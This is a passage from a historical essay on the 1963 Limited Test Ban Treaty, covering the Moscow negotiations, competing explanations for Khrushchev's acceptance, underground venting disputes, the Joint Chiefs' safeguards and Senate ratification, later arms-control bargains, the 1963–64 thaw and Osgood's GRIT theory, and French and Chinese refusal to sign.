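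Khrushchev answered in East Berlin on 2 July. He again accused the West of using inspections for espionage, and called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which would make inspection irrelevant. This time he did not ask for a moratorium on underground tests. He also asked for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe, and left unclear whether the test ban depended on it.

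American officials were still unsure a week later whether they could get the limited treaty. At a meeting on 9 July, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, questioned whether the treaty had any advantages. Kennedy told him that "such a ban is to the advantage of the U.S." and treated the matter as closed. His envoy, Averell Harriman, had instructions to try for a complete ban and, if that failed, conclude a limited one.

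Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham met Khrushchev on 15 July. They raised the complete ban to make clear that they preferred it, and Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered in December, though ACDA dates the withdrawal to after the signing. When the visitors offered safeguards against spying, he compared them to a cat promising to leave the bacon alone. That left the limited ban, and the two sides agreed on it the same day.

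The negotiators spent the next ten days on the details. The Americans wanted to allow nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, but gave this up when Khrushchev objected that world opinion would not understand it. They also needed a clause on leaving the treaty, because the Senate would insist on one. Harriman's version allowed withdrawal if another country's nuclear explosions threatened a party's security. Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, refused to mention explosions, possibly because the wording so plainly referred to China. They settled on "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty, which meant the same thing. Harriman put off the non-aggression pact by saying that the United States and Britain would have to consult their allies, and it became a passage in the closing communiqué. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July. Goodby recognised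 the text as his draft of the previous summer with "very minor changes".

### Five explanations

The United States had offered versions of the 1963 treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the ministers signed a text close to the last of these. American terms therefore changed little between August 1962 and July 1963, but Khrushchev dropped his demand for a halt to underground tests. Any good explanation of the treaty has to account for this, and the evidence about his reasons is thin. Much of it is guesswork by American officials, and some is what he chose to tell foreigners.

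Burr and Montford write that the dangers of the Cuban missile crisis increased both sides' interest in a treaty. Goodby said "there is clearly a lot to" the idea that "looking down the atomic barrel" had moved Kennedy and Khrushchev. All three knew about the negotiations, and the crisis fell between the Soviet refusal of a limited ban and the Soviet acceptance of one. The crisis also seems to have prompted Khrushchev's December 1962 letter, which started the exchange that led to the Moscow negotiations.

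The limited treaty was already available in November 1962, so a frightened Khrushchev could have signed it then. He refused it for another seven months, and Jacobson and Stein record Soviet atmospheric tests in December, weeks after the crisis. He may have wanted a complete ban first and settled for the limited one when that failed. In that case, fear explains why he kept negotiating but not why he accepted these terms in July 1963.

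Public alarm about fallout fits the treaty's scope very well, since the treaty bans the tests that spread fallout and allows underground tests, which normally do not. Khrushchev told Harriman that a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water met the demands of world opinion. Kennedy also worried about public opinion, and in April 1962 he asked his advisers to schedule a Nevada test late in the series because he feared photographs of the mushroom cloud.

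Alarm about fallout does not explain well why the ban came in 1963. The alarm began in 1954, yet the United States and the Soviet Union tested on a record scale in 1961 and 1962. Those tests increased fallout, which may have strengthened the case for a ban, but they also gave each military much of the data it wanted from atmospheric testing, so leaders lost less by banning it.

**Isolating China.** Kennedy badly wanted to hinder China's efforts to build a nuclear bomb. In March 1963 he called the prospect of 15 to 25 nuclear powers "the greatest possible danger and hazard", stronger language than he usually used about the Soviet arsenal. His advisers hoped a treaty would put pressure on Beijing, and he told Harriman to find out whether Moscow might join in action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev showed no interest, saying the Chinese would be "more restrained" once they had nuclear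 weapons.

Khrushchev did have his own quarrel with Beijing, and while Harriman was in Moscow, a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was there attacking Soviet policy on a range of issues. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to expose China as unwilling to cooperate on an issue that people everywhere cared deeply about. Gromyko's wife said much the same to the American ambassador at a reception. The treaty could serve this purpose even if it did not stop China from building a bomb. The rift had been growing for years, though, so it explains why the summer of 1963 was a good moment for a treaty but not why Khrushchev had begun to look for an agreement.

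Soviet leaders feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons, either on its own or through the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a jointly run NATO fleet with nuclear missiles. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999), a history of the European settlement up to 1963, treats this fear as central to American and Soviet policy. Signing the test ban would make it harder for West Germany to build a bomb. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer was bitter about the treaty, although his complaint to American officials was that it might imply recognition of East Germany.

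Khrushchev's request for a non-aggression pact shows that he was thinking about Germany in July 1963, since such a pact would have helped to confirm the country's division. But he accepted a mention of the pact in a communiqué instead and agreed to the test ban. The Multilateral Force had also alarmed him in August 1962, when he rejected the same treaty. The German question therefore helps to explain why Moscow would value a test ban in any year, but it is less useful for explaining why Khrushchev accepted one in 1963.

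The generals and weapons laboratories could accept the limited ban because it let them keep testing underground. McCone had first suggested a treaty of this kind in 1959 to protect underground testing. McNamara, the defence secretary, told Kennedy in July 1962 that under an atmospheric ban the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. A few days before the signing, he told Adenauer that the treaty would leave America with nuclear technology "which the Soviets will never be able to obtain". The Joint Chiefs would have preferred to test everywhere, and supported the treaty only in return for promises Kennedy made before the Senate approved it.

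This explains why the Americans had been able to offer the limited ban for years but could not get agreement at home on a complete one. Khrushchev, however, had no purely military reason to accept the limited ban, because it let the Americans keep the tests in which they were ahead.

The crisis was therefore one of several causes of the test ban, and it contributed less to the ban than to the hotline. It probably made both leaders more willing to bargain in the winter of 1962, when they might otherwise have let the talks lapse. When that bargaining failed over inspections, Khrushchev saw that he could not get a complete ban on terms he would accept. The limited treaty was still possible, and by July 1963 it offered him a popular agreement, a way to embarrass China and, as the CIA noted at the time, a chance to cut defence spending at home. The draft of August 1962 would still have been available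 without the crisis, but it is much less certain that Khrushchev would have taken it up in 1963.

### What the treaty stopped, and the leaks

The American, British and Soviet governments stopped testing in the atmosphere, although France and China refused to sign the treaty and continued for years. This benefited public health. In 2001, American government researchers tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

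The treaty did little to slow the arms race. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground, where testing became routine, and weapons designers kept working. The treaty also did little to stop other countries from developing nuclear weapons. An American intelligence report of April 1964, included in National Security Archive (2013), a second collection of declassified documents, found that neither geology nor cost would stop a country from testing its first bomb underground. Many officials had wanted a complete ban to prevent this, but it became less likely once the fallout had gone and the Soviets had withdrawn their offer of inspections.

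Underground tests also leaked, which specialists call venting. The treaty forbade any explosion that put "radioactive debris" outside the testing country's borders. Some American negotiators had foreseen that underground shots would sometimes do this, but before signing, the parties never discussed what "debris" meant. Moscow took it to mean solid particles, while Washington counted gases as well.

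On 15 January 1965 a Soviet test released material that US Air Force monitors collected in the Far East. Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who denied that anything had crossed the border. The same exchange followed a much larger test in October 1966. In February 1967 the Soviet government asked Washington to stop raising these incidents, because people could exploit them to undermine the treaty.

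American tests leaked too. On 18 December 1970 an underground test in Nevada called Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air. Particles reached Canada, and the United States suspended underground testing for six months while it improved its methods. When Dobrynin complained, an American official handed him a note about Soviet leaks in the same month.

In 1971 a State Department official told a British colleague that both countries benefited from the "existing gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". He may have meant a habit rather than a formal bargain. Washington had more to gain from it, because it feared that publicity would turn people against all nuclear testing, while Moscow faced little pressure from public opinion at home. The Americans kept protesting in private, partly to have a record to show Congress. Soviet tests kept leaking, with six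 releases in the year before that conversation. The American government did not publicly admit that it had been sending these protests until May 1986, after the Chernobyl reactor accident.

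## What the Joint Chiefs and the Senate got in return for treaties

Before the Senate voted on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Baneberry leak came from a test in that programme. The Chiefs had argued against a test ban until that summer, and Burr and Montford judge that the treaty would have failed if the Chiefs had testified against it.

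### How the Chiefs came round

In April 1963, when Washington was still offering a complete test ban, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) sent McNamara a memorandum opposing it. They expected the Soviets to keep testing small weapons underground, below the size American instruments could detect, and thought the Soviets were ahead in very large weapons. The United States could keep or gain superiority, they wrote, "only through an energetic test program in all environments". This was also an argument against a limited ban.

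The day after Khrushchev and Harriman agreed on the limited ban in Moscow, the Joint Chiefs assessed it in the *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). They preferred it to a complete ban because it needed no inspectors and underground tests would keep the weapons laboratories busy. But they thought it would stop the United States from studying weapons of 10 to 100 megatons, from fully testing how a nuclear explosion's electromagnetic pulse would affect its missile silos, and from letting troops train with live nuclear weapons. They concluded that the ban would put the United States at a military disadvantage of uncertain size, and that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it.

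The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty in August, after it was signed. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* repeats most of their July assessment of the technical balance, with the Soviets ahead in large weapons and the Americans ahead in small ones. But the Chiefs had changed their conditions for a treaty. In July these had included continued underground testing and readiness to resume atmospheric tests. In August the Chiefs treated both as separate matters for the United States to settle at home, and added a condition that let political gains make up for military losses. The first such gain they named was a deeper split between the Soviet Union and China. They also acknowledged that they had never attached much importance to the very large weapons that the treaty would rule out.

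The Chiefs said they had set aside their earlier positions and judged this treaty on its merits. By August they could no longer change its terms, but they could still affect the Senate vote, so they could ask for something in return.

The Joint Chiefs asked for four safeguards in return for supporting the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The first was a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests to improve American weapons. The second was modern nuclear laboratories with enough good work to attract and keep scientists. The third was the equipment and staff to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviets broke the treaty or national security required it. The fourth was better means of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work. The United States could do all of this without Soviet consent. The Chiefs worried most that "euphoria" over the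 treaty would make Americans and their allies less willing to pay for defence, and the safeguards committed the government to spending in advance.

Much of the list was already in circulation. In February 1963, while the White House was still pursuing a complete ban, the Atomic Energy Commission had drawn up a plan for staying ready to test under a treaty. According to Burr and Montford, the plan included strong laboratories, underground testing in Nevada and atmospheric test sites in the Pacific. The commission did not get everything it wanted, but officials had begun working out what the military would need in return for its support before they knew what kind of treaty they would have.

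### The hearings and Kennedy's letter

McNamara, Secretary of State Rusk, Taylor, Atomic Energy Commission chairman Glenn Seaborg, and McCone, who now headed the CIA, testified for the treaty, *Time* reported. General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, testified against it in a closed session that the Pentagon's civilian leaders had not known about. *Time*'s *Of Treaties & Togas* quotes him telling the senators that the treaty was "not in the best interests of the U.S." He doubted that the country could or would keep its nuclear superiority if it ratified the treaty.

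Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, objected mainly that the United States would be unable to perfect a missile defence under the treaty. He admitted one might cost $50 billion but thought national survival could depend on it. Harold Brown, who ran research at the Pentagon and had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, disagreed. The Chiefs had also concluded that the American missile defence programme did not depend on atmospheric tests, though such tests would have produced a better system.

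The Chiefs did not all support the treaty equally. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told senators he would probably have opposed it if the government had not already initialled it. Still, none of the Chiefs asked the Senate to reject it, which mattered because most senators could not judge the technical dispute themselves. One of them, Thomas Kuchel, asked the chemist Willard Libby how to vote when scientists and generals disagreed, and Libby told him to make up his own mind.

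On 9 September the Senate's two party leaders, the Democrat Mike Mansfield and the Republican Everett Dirksen, asked Kennedy for a written statement of his policy. His reply the next day, *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances", which covered the four safeguards in his own words and went beyond them. He promised strategic forces able to destroy any aggressor even after a surprise attack. At Eisenhower's suggestion, he confirmed that the treaty did not limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons in war. He also promised to act if anyone used Cuba, where Soviet troops remained, to get around the treaty. Eleven months after the missile crisis, some senators evidently still needed reassurance about the island, so the crisis had created another objection to the treaty as well as a reason to support it.

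Dirksen endorsed the treaty on 11 September and put Kennedy's letter on the record. Medalia's study of the safeguards for Congress, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009), credits the assurances with winning Dirksen and, through him, the Senate. The vote was 80 to 19, so fifteen supporters would have had to change sides to defeat the treaty. That margin suggests Kennedy might have conceded more than he needed to, but the vote came after the Chiefs and Dirksen had endorsed the treaty, which also had strong public support. Nobody can say how many senators would have followed the Chiefs if they had testified against it. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide who worked on the test ban, later said that the Chiefs had charged a "high price".

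### What the safeguards cost

The largest concession was continued underground testing, which the United States carried on until September 1992, 29 years after the Senate vote. Hugh DeWitt (1983), in a *Physics Today* debate on a comprehensive ban, counted almost one nuclear explosion a week worldwide, most of them underground. Kennedy's promise was one cause of the American tests, but he had also wanted a treaty that allowed them, and they were already under way when he wrote his letter. The promise made it harder for a later president to cut them back quietly.

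The underground tests also proved more useful than the Chiefs had expected in 1963. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, told a Senate committee that without the tests since 1963 the country would have had systems perhaps a fraction as effective as the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles. Those two missiles were the first American ones to carry several warheads that could each strike a separate target. Walske added that without the tests the country would most likely have had no prospect of an effective missile defence, which Teller had expected the treaty to prevent.

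Staying ready to resume atmospheric testing had cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by 1993, according to Burr and Montford. The money paid for ships, aircraft, laboratories and a permanent staff, with facilities in Nevada, Hawaii and on Johnston Island in the Pacific. The United States never used them for atmospheric tests. In 1976 President Ford reduced the commitment from prompt resumption to a "basic capability", partly because underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important. Congress ended the funding in 1993.

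The fourth safeguard, better monitoring of nuclear tests, helped arms control by making a complete ban easier to check. In August 1963 American officials were planning new monitoring stations in Scandinavia, East Asia and the southern hemisphere, as well as satellites to watch for explosions in space. The United States expanded its detection system considerably in the following years.

Some of Kennedy's other assurances required little new effort. The United States was already building 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris missile submarines, and its warhead factories were running at full capacity. Medalia suggests that this is why the Chiefs did not ask for a safeguard on weapons production.

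### Bargains over missiles

Later presidents faced similar demands over limits on missiles and bombers. In 1972 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and the Joint Chiefs supported the SALT I agreements on the understanding that Congress would pay for new weapons, including the Trident missile submarine and the B-1 bomber. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, objected that SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States, and won an amendment requesting that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

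In June 1979, days before he signed SALT II, President Carter approved development of the MX, a large land-based missile designed to carry ten warheads, to help the treaty's chances. Several senators also wanted higher defence spending before they would consider voting for the treaty, and that December Carter proposed an increase. The Senate never voted on SALT II, but the United States deployed the MX in 1986.

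In 2010, while the Senate was considering New START, President Obama offered a ten-year programme of spending on warheads and the ageing factories that maintain them. The Senate approved the treaty that December. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had pressed hardest for the money, voted against the treaty, but the spending may have made it easier for other Republicans to vote in favour.

### The vote that safeguards did not win

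Versions of the original safeguards reappeared in two later debates about nuclear testing. In 1990, after the United States had renegotiated the checks on compliance, the Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions by 98 votes to 0, and attached a revised set of safeguards. In 1999 it adopted another set for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, then rejected the treaty.

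| Subject | 1963 | 1990 | 1999, never in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "Aggressive" underground testing | "Effective" underground testing within treaty limits | No tests; research to keep existing warheads safe and reliable |
| Laboratories | Modern facilities that attract and keep scientists | Same | Same |
| Readiness | Prompt resumption of atmospheric tests | Basic capability to resume banned tests | Basic capability to resume banned tests |
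| Monitoring | Better detection and intelligence | Separate programmes for detection and intelligence | Same |
| Leaving the treaty | No safeguard | No safeguard | Withdrawal if the president decides that the warheads need testing |

President Clinton had announced the last set of safeguards in 1995 as a condition of his support for a complete test ban. The Joint Chiefs accepted it, and their chairman, General Henry Shelton, told the Senate they supported the treaty "with the safeguards package". Joseph Biden, then a senator, argued that the Senate should write the safeguards into its approval because, unlike Clinton's statement, they would then bind later presidents. Even Jesse Helms, a leading opponent of the treaty, had no objection to them, and the Senate added them without a vote against. The treaty then failed by 48 votes to 51, with one senator voting present. No Democrat voted against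 it, and only four Republicans voted for it.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty gave the Chiefs a weaker bargain than the 1963 treaty, which ended atmospheric tests but let them keep underground ones. The new treaty banned all nuclear tests. In return, Clinton could offer research, computer simulation and a way out of the treaty, but many opponents believed that only testing could show whether the weapons worked.

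Opponents could also vote no and lose little of what the safeguards offered. Congress had set up the research programme in 1993, before there was a treaty to vote on. By Medalia's count, Congress provided $68.9 billion for the programme between the 1996 and 2008 budget years, although the treaty failed partway through that period.

Critics also had reason to doubt that such promises would last. The Senate had made continued underground testing one of its 1990 safeguards, and two years later Congress suspended testing. Medalia adds that the safeguards were too general for anyone to easily measure whether a government was keeping them. Supporters of the treaty could point to new laboratories and supercomputers, while opponents pointed to old factories and a shortage of experienced weapons designers.

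### Whether the price defeats the purpose

Medalia thought in 2009 that a stronger package might still win a second vote on the test ban. Speeches rarely change senators' minds, he argued, but bargaining often does, because undecided senators can get something for their votes. If 66 senators already support a treaty, the 67th can set the terms, and the treaty passes only if the other 66 can accept them. For the test ban, those terms would probably include new warhead factories and more money for nuclear forces. Supporters who saw the ban as a step towards disarmament might then decide it was no longer worth having.

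The safeguards Kennedy promised in 1963 helped win approval for a treaty that supporters still wanted. They did not bring back atmospheric testing, so the public health gain remained. But they worked against the hope that the treaty would slow the arms race, though the United States would probably have developed many of its new weapons without the promise, since the treaty allowed underground tests.

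The safeguards did more harm to the next treaty. The 1963 treaty committed its parties to seek an end to all testing, but the safeguards gave the laboratories a large programme that a complete ban would have closed. In a later memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited that programme in arguing against a complete ban. They wrote that the United States had made its commitment when it was superior in strategic weapons, that its lead in missiles had since disappeared, and that only the laboratories and underground tests had slowed the loss of its technological lead. In 1983 DeWitt, a critic from inside the weapons establishment, was still urging the laboratories to drop their opposition to a complete ban.

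The safeguards could not keep nuclear testing going once the Soviet threat had gone. Congress suspended American tests in 1992 through an amendment to a spending bill, which, unlike a treaty, did not need a two-thirds vote.

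## The thaw of 1963 and 1964 and how it ended

On 9 October 1963, two days after he ratified the test ban, Kennedy announced that American grain dealers could sell wheat to the Soviet Union, which had had a bad harvest. Over the next eight months the two governments took several more steps to improve relations, most of them without a treaty.

### What each side gave

| Date | Step | United States | Soviet Union |
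|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 1963 | Wheat sale | Let private dealers sell grain | Paid for it |
| 17 October 1963 | UN resolution on weapons in orbit | Promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit | Made the same promise |
| After November 1963 | Troops in Germany | Withdrew about 14,000 | Withdrew about 20,000 |
| After November 1963 | Military budgets | Held spending down | Held spending down |
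| 20 April 1964 | Bomb material | Cut plutonium output by 20 per cent and enriched uranium by 40 per cent | Cut output of uranium-235 by an unstated amount |
| 1 June 1964 | Consular convention | Accepted rules for consulates and for the treatment of arrested citizens | Accepted the same rules |

The wheat sale was ordinary trade, and the Soviet Union made no military concession in return. The promise to keep weapons out of orbit also required little of either country, because neither had put any there. George Bunn and David Holloway explain in *Arms Control without Treaties* (1998) that the two governments made separate but identical declarations in support of the UN resolution. The promise became legally binding only with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

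The cuts in bomb material went further, because they affected weapons programmes already running. Johnson announced the American cuts at a lunch for newspaper executives in New York. He ordered a further reduction in enriched uranium over four years. The percentages in the table include earlier reductions. According to the State Department, he said he had consulted closely with Khrushchev and the British prime minister, and Khrushchev released his own announcement in Moscow at the same time. The preparation was hurried. Three days earlier Johnson had asked whether he could mention parallel Soviet action, and his question crossed with a message from Moscow on the same subject, as Khrushchev noted in his *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*.

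Neither side could check the other's cuts. A news report from the time, reproduced in Realtime1960s' *LBJ Addresses AP Luncheon in New York*, noted that there was no provision for inspection and that nobody knew how much the Soviet cut would reduce total output. The United States also had plenty of bomb material to spare. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified documents on the subject, cites an estimate that by 1960 American plants were making enough for more than 7,000 weapons a year.

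The account of the troop withdrawals comes from Bunn, a former American arms control negotiator, who took the figures from his own earlier book. His son Matthew, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, says the military budgets were reduced, while Bunn and Holloway say they were frozen. Matthew Bunn (2023) reports in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* that the governments consulted informally before each of these steps but did not negotiate the details. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

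The consular convention was a formal treaty and so needed the Senate, which did not approve it until 1967.

### What each side refused

Harriman promised to consult the allies about the non-aggression pact Khrushchev wanted, but no agreement followed. West Germany objected to anything that treated the division of Germany as permanent, and Washington was not willing to override it for a pact that would not have removed any weapons.

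On 21 January 1964 Johnson sent the disarmament conference in Geneva a list of American proposals. He suggested a ban on using force to change borders, observation posts to reduce the risk of war by mistake, and agreements against passing nuclear weapons to other states. He also proposed that both sides stop producing material for nuclear weapons, an idea Eisenhower had first put forward, and freeze the number of their long-range missiles and bombers. The freeze was a new idea, but Burr calls it "stillborn" because it would have preserved an American lead.

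The production cutoff had the same defect. In February Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet delegate, asked William Foster of the American disarmament agency why Moscow should accept a cutoff when the United States had been making nuclear material for five years longer. Foster replied that Washington had offered to transfer more of its stock to peaceful uses than it would ask the Soviets to transfer. The American cable records no answer. Tsarapkin had good reason to object, since the Joint Chiefs had estimated in 1961 that a cutoff in mid-1963 would leave the United States with three times as much nuclear material as the Soviet Union.

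In June 1964 the Americans nevertheless presented a plan for verifying a cutoff. Inspectors would stay outside uranium enrichment plants and measure what went in and out, have full access to plutonium extraction plants, and make a limited number of visits to suspected secret sites. Britain, which still depended on American supplies of bomb material, privately told Washington that it could not support a cutoff either. Glenn Seaborg, who had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that the idea lost its appeal in Washington towards the end of the decade because the Soviet stockpile was catching up with the American one.

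The Soviet and American governments tended to offer measures that would preserve what they already had. Khrushchev wanted to settle the borders of Eastern Europe, and Johnson wanted to stop the missile race while the United States was ahead. The steps they took in 1963 and 1964 addressed neither issue.

### Osgood's theory and Etzioni's test

Some social scientists thought that the gestures had caused the thaw. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which proposed a way for enemies to reverse an arms race without first trusting each other. He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One government announces that it intends to reduce tension, takes a small, low-risk step, and invites the other to respond in any way it likes. If the other side responds, the next step can be larger. If it does not, the first government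 takes more small steps anyway, because a suspicious enemy will probably dismiss a single gesture as a trick.

Osgood set further conditions, according to an article in the American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987). The steps should cover several fields, such as trade, science and law as well as weapons. The other side should not be able to predict them. They should continue for a considerable time, even if tension rises elsewhere.

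Bunn and Holloway compare GRIT with two similar strategies. In tit-for-tat, a government makes one cooperative move and then copies whatever the other side does. In conditional reciprocity, it states in advance what it will do and what it requires in return. They report that statistical studies found GRIT more effective than tit-for-tat, apparently because a single gesture without a request does not overcome the inertia of the other side's bureaucracy. In the US-Soviet cases they reviewed, however, conditional reciprocity worked best. Officials are reluctant to move first when they cannot predict the response.

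The sociologist Amitai Etzioni applied Osgood's theory to 1963 in a 1967 article, *The Kennedy Experiment*. In his account, Kennedy began the sequence with the American University speech, and the Soviet Union responded with concessions and then with its own proposals. The order of events partly supports this. According to *Clinton St. Quarterly*, the Soviet Union ordered a stop to strategic bomber production five days after the speech. Khrushchev dropped his demand for a halt to underground tests three weeks after the speech.

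The magazine counts the hotline among the speech's results, but Moscow had accepted the line two months before Kennedy spoke. Khrushchev had also already agreed to the Moscow talks, and the treaty they produced was largely the previous summer's draft. The speech may have influenced the mood of the negotiations and perhaps Khrushchev's decision in July, but it did not start work on either agreement.

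Kennedy also did not quite follow Osgood's advice. His promise on testing was conditional reciprocity, since it depended on other countries' restraint, and his staff had sounded out the Soviets before the speech. The cuts in bomb material were even less like GRIT, because the two leaders arranged them by letter. Writers also disagree about whether Kennedy knew the theory. Matthew Bunn states in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. According to *Clinton St. Quarterly*, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had only recently heard of GRIT himself and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy could have read the book even if Bundy had not, but if he planned nothing beyond the speech, he was not following Osgood's programme.

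A larger problem is that Etzioni's experiment had no control. The gestures of 1963 came within a year of the Cuban crisis, and the goodwill they met may have owed more to the crisis than to the gestures. Khrushchev's earlier troop cuts offer a rough comparison. Between 1953 and 1961 he cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men without asking for anything specific in return. The Eisenhower administration called the cuts propaganda and made no cooperative response. Osgood might have answered that Khrushchev spoiled the effect by boasting about his missiles and promising to bury capitalism, and Bunn and Holloway make this point about his speeches. Still, the smaller gestures of 1963 succeeded where his much larger one had failed, which suggests that the crisis changed how each side read the other's moves.

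### How the thaw faded

Etzioni thought the Kennedy administration itself had stopped the experiment in the autumn of 1963. In the passage that *Clinton St. Quarterly* quotes, he attributes this to officials' feeling that Western hopes for further agreements were running too high, West Germany's increasingly bitter objections, and the coming election year. He also thought Soviet proposals had put Washington in an awkward position, because it had to respond or lose the new atmosphere.

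The thaw continued after Kennedy's murder on 22 November 1963. Johnson sent his proposals to Geneva two months later, and the cuts in bomb material and the consular convention both came in his first seven months as president. Etzioni's account of the thaw ends too early because, as Matthew Bunn points out, it leaves out the steps taken under Johnson.

The test ban had weakened one source of pressure for further arms control agreements. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the campaign against testing had been effective because parents feared strontium-90, a radioactive isotope in fallout, in their children's milk. Support disappeared once atmospheric testing stopped, and campaigners could then appeal only to the general danger of nuclear war, which had never moved as many people.

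On 14 October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. Leonid Brezhnev took over the Communist Party and Alexei Kosygin became premier. Washington lost the man who had written to Kennedy after the Cuban missile crisis and traded announcements with Johnson, and the new leaders began to increase the armed forces that he had cut. They stayed in contact with Washington, and the State Department's Office of the Historian titles the November 1964 to February 1965 section of its published documents on relations with Moscow "Starting Over With the New Regime".

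The Vietnam War ended that new start. On 7 February 1965, after communist forces attacked an American base in South Vietnam, American aircraft bombed the North while Kosygin was in Hanoi, the northern capital. The Soviet government could not easily sign friendly agreements with a country that was bombing its ally, especially while China was accusing the Soviets of being soft on the Americans. The heading for the rest of 1965 is "Vietnam and the Deterioration of Relations", and the one for 1966 and early 1967 is "A 'Controlled' Freeze". "Controlled" seems fair, since the two governments stopped making friendly gestures to each other but kept talking about space and the spread of nuclear weapons.

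The Vietnam War probably prevented some minor agreements between the two countries. The case that it prevented a limit on missiles is weaker, because Moscow had turned that down a year before the bombing. The Soviet Union was building long-range missiles to catch up with the United States and would not accept a freeze until it had. The last item in the table came eight months before the bombing and four months before Khrushchev fell from power. By then the two sides had already made most of the agreements that required little of either.

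Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, judge that neither superpower showed any serious willingness to risk nuclear war after October 1962, even as fighting grew in Vietnam and elsewhere. The leaders remained careful with each other for years after they stopped concluding agreements, so fading fear of nuclear war does not explain the end of the thaw well.

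### A missed détente or an unseen one

The historian Vojtech Mastny (2008) subtitled *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* "a missed opportunity for Détente?" According to a student summary posted online, *An Abstract of Vojtech Masny's "The 1963 Nuclear Test Ban Treaty"*, his answer is yes, because Washington did not press Khrushchev to turn the limited ban into a complete one. If that is his argument, Khrushchev's refusal to admit any inspectors weakens it. The non-aggression pact, which Khrushchev wanted and Washington let drop, is a better candidate for the missed opportunity. But pursuing it would have caused a quarrel with West Germany, and a pact might have made little difference once the bombing of North Vietnam began.

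Hal Brands takes nearly the opposite view in *Progress Unseen* (2006), which traces the origins of détente to American arms control policy between 1963 and 1968. He argues that cooperation continued after 1965, though less visibly, and led to the treaties on space and on the spread of nuclear weapons. Those treaties are good evidence for his view, but neither limited the missiles that the two countries were building. The chapter *First Steps toward SALT, 1966–1969* describes Johnson's failed attempts to limit those missiles. Johnson and his defence secretary, McNamara, believed that the Soviet economy could not bear an arms race and that Moscow would therefore concede American superiority. The chapter finds the same overconfidence about economic pressure in their decision to bomb North Vietnam.

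Sokov (2019), in *Arms Control During Detente*, goes further than either in denying that the thaw of 1963 had any lasting effect. He dates détente from 1969 and attributes it to changes in the balance of power. His denial is too strong, since the test ban and the hotline both survived, and the 1963 pledge to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit became law. His argument is more convincing for the superpowers' own arsenals, which no agreement capped until 1972.

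The thaw was therefore short. It began in June 1963, about eight months after the Cuban crisis, when the two governments signed the hotline agreement. They signed the last agreement of the period on 1 June 1964, just under a year later. If the months in which Johnson and the new Soviet leaders still hoped for more agreements are included, the thaw lasted about twenty months, until the bombing of February 1965.

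## France, China and the path to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Talks on the spread of nuclear weapons continued despite the freeze in US-Soviet relations over Vietnam, and led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1968. The treaty separates the states that already had nuclear weapons from those that promise never to get them. France and China had objected to that kind of division in 1963, when they refused to sign the test ban.

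### Why France and China refused the test ban

France exploded its first nuclear weapon in 1960, and President Charles de Gaulle wanted a nuclear force that no ally could veto. Alberque (2017) recounts in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* that de Gaulle proposed in 1958 that the United States, Britain and France direct NATO's nuclear strategy together. Washington rejected the idea, and in 1959 he began withdrawing French forces from NATO's commands.

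At a press conference in July 1963, de Gaulle said that France would not sign the test ban. He also declined an American offer of help that might have made some French tests unnecessary. Washington put little pressure on him. In a February 1963 memorandum, included in *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010), McNamara had advised Kennedy not to press de Gaulle hard.

China's nuclear weapons programme began in January 1955, when Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale effort during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, write that he knew China could not match American nuclear strength but thought even a few weapons would raise its standing. A second crisis in the Strait in 1958, and American nuclear weapons on Taiwan, confirmed his decision. Unlike the Cuban crisis, which made two nuclear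 powers more willing to bargain, the Strait crises helped persuade a country without nuclear weapons to build them.

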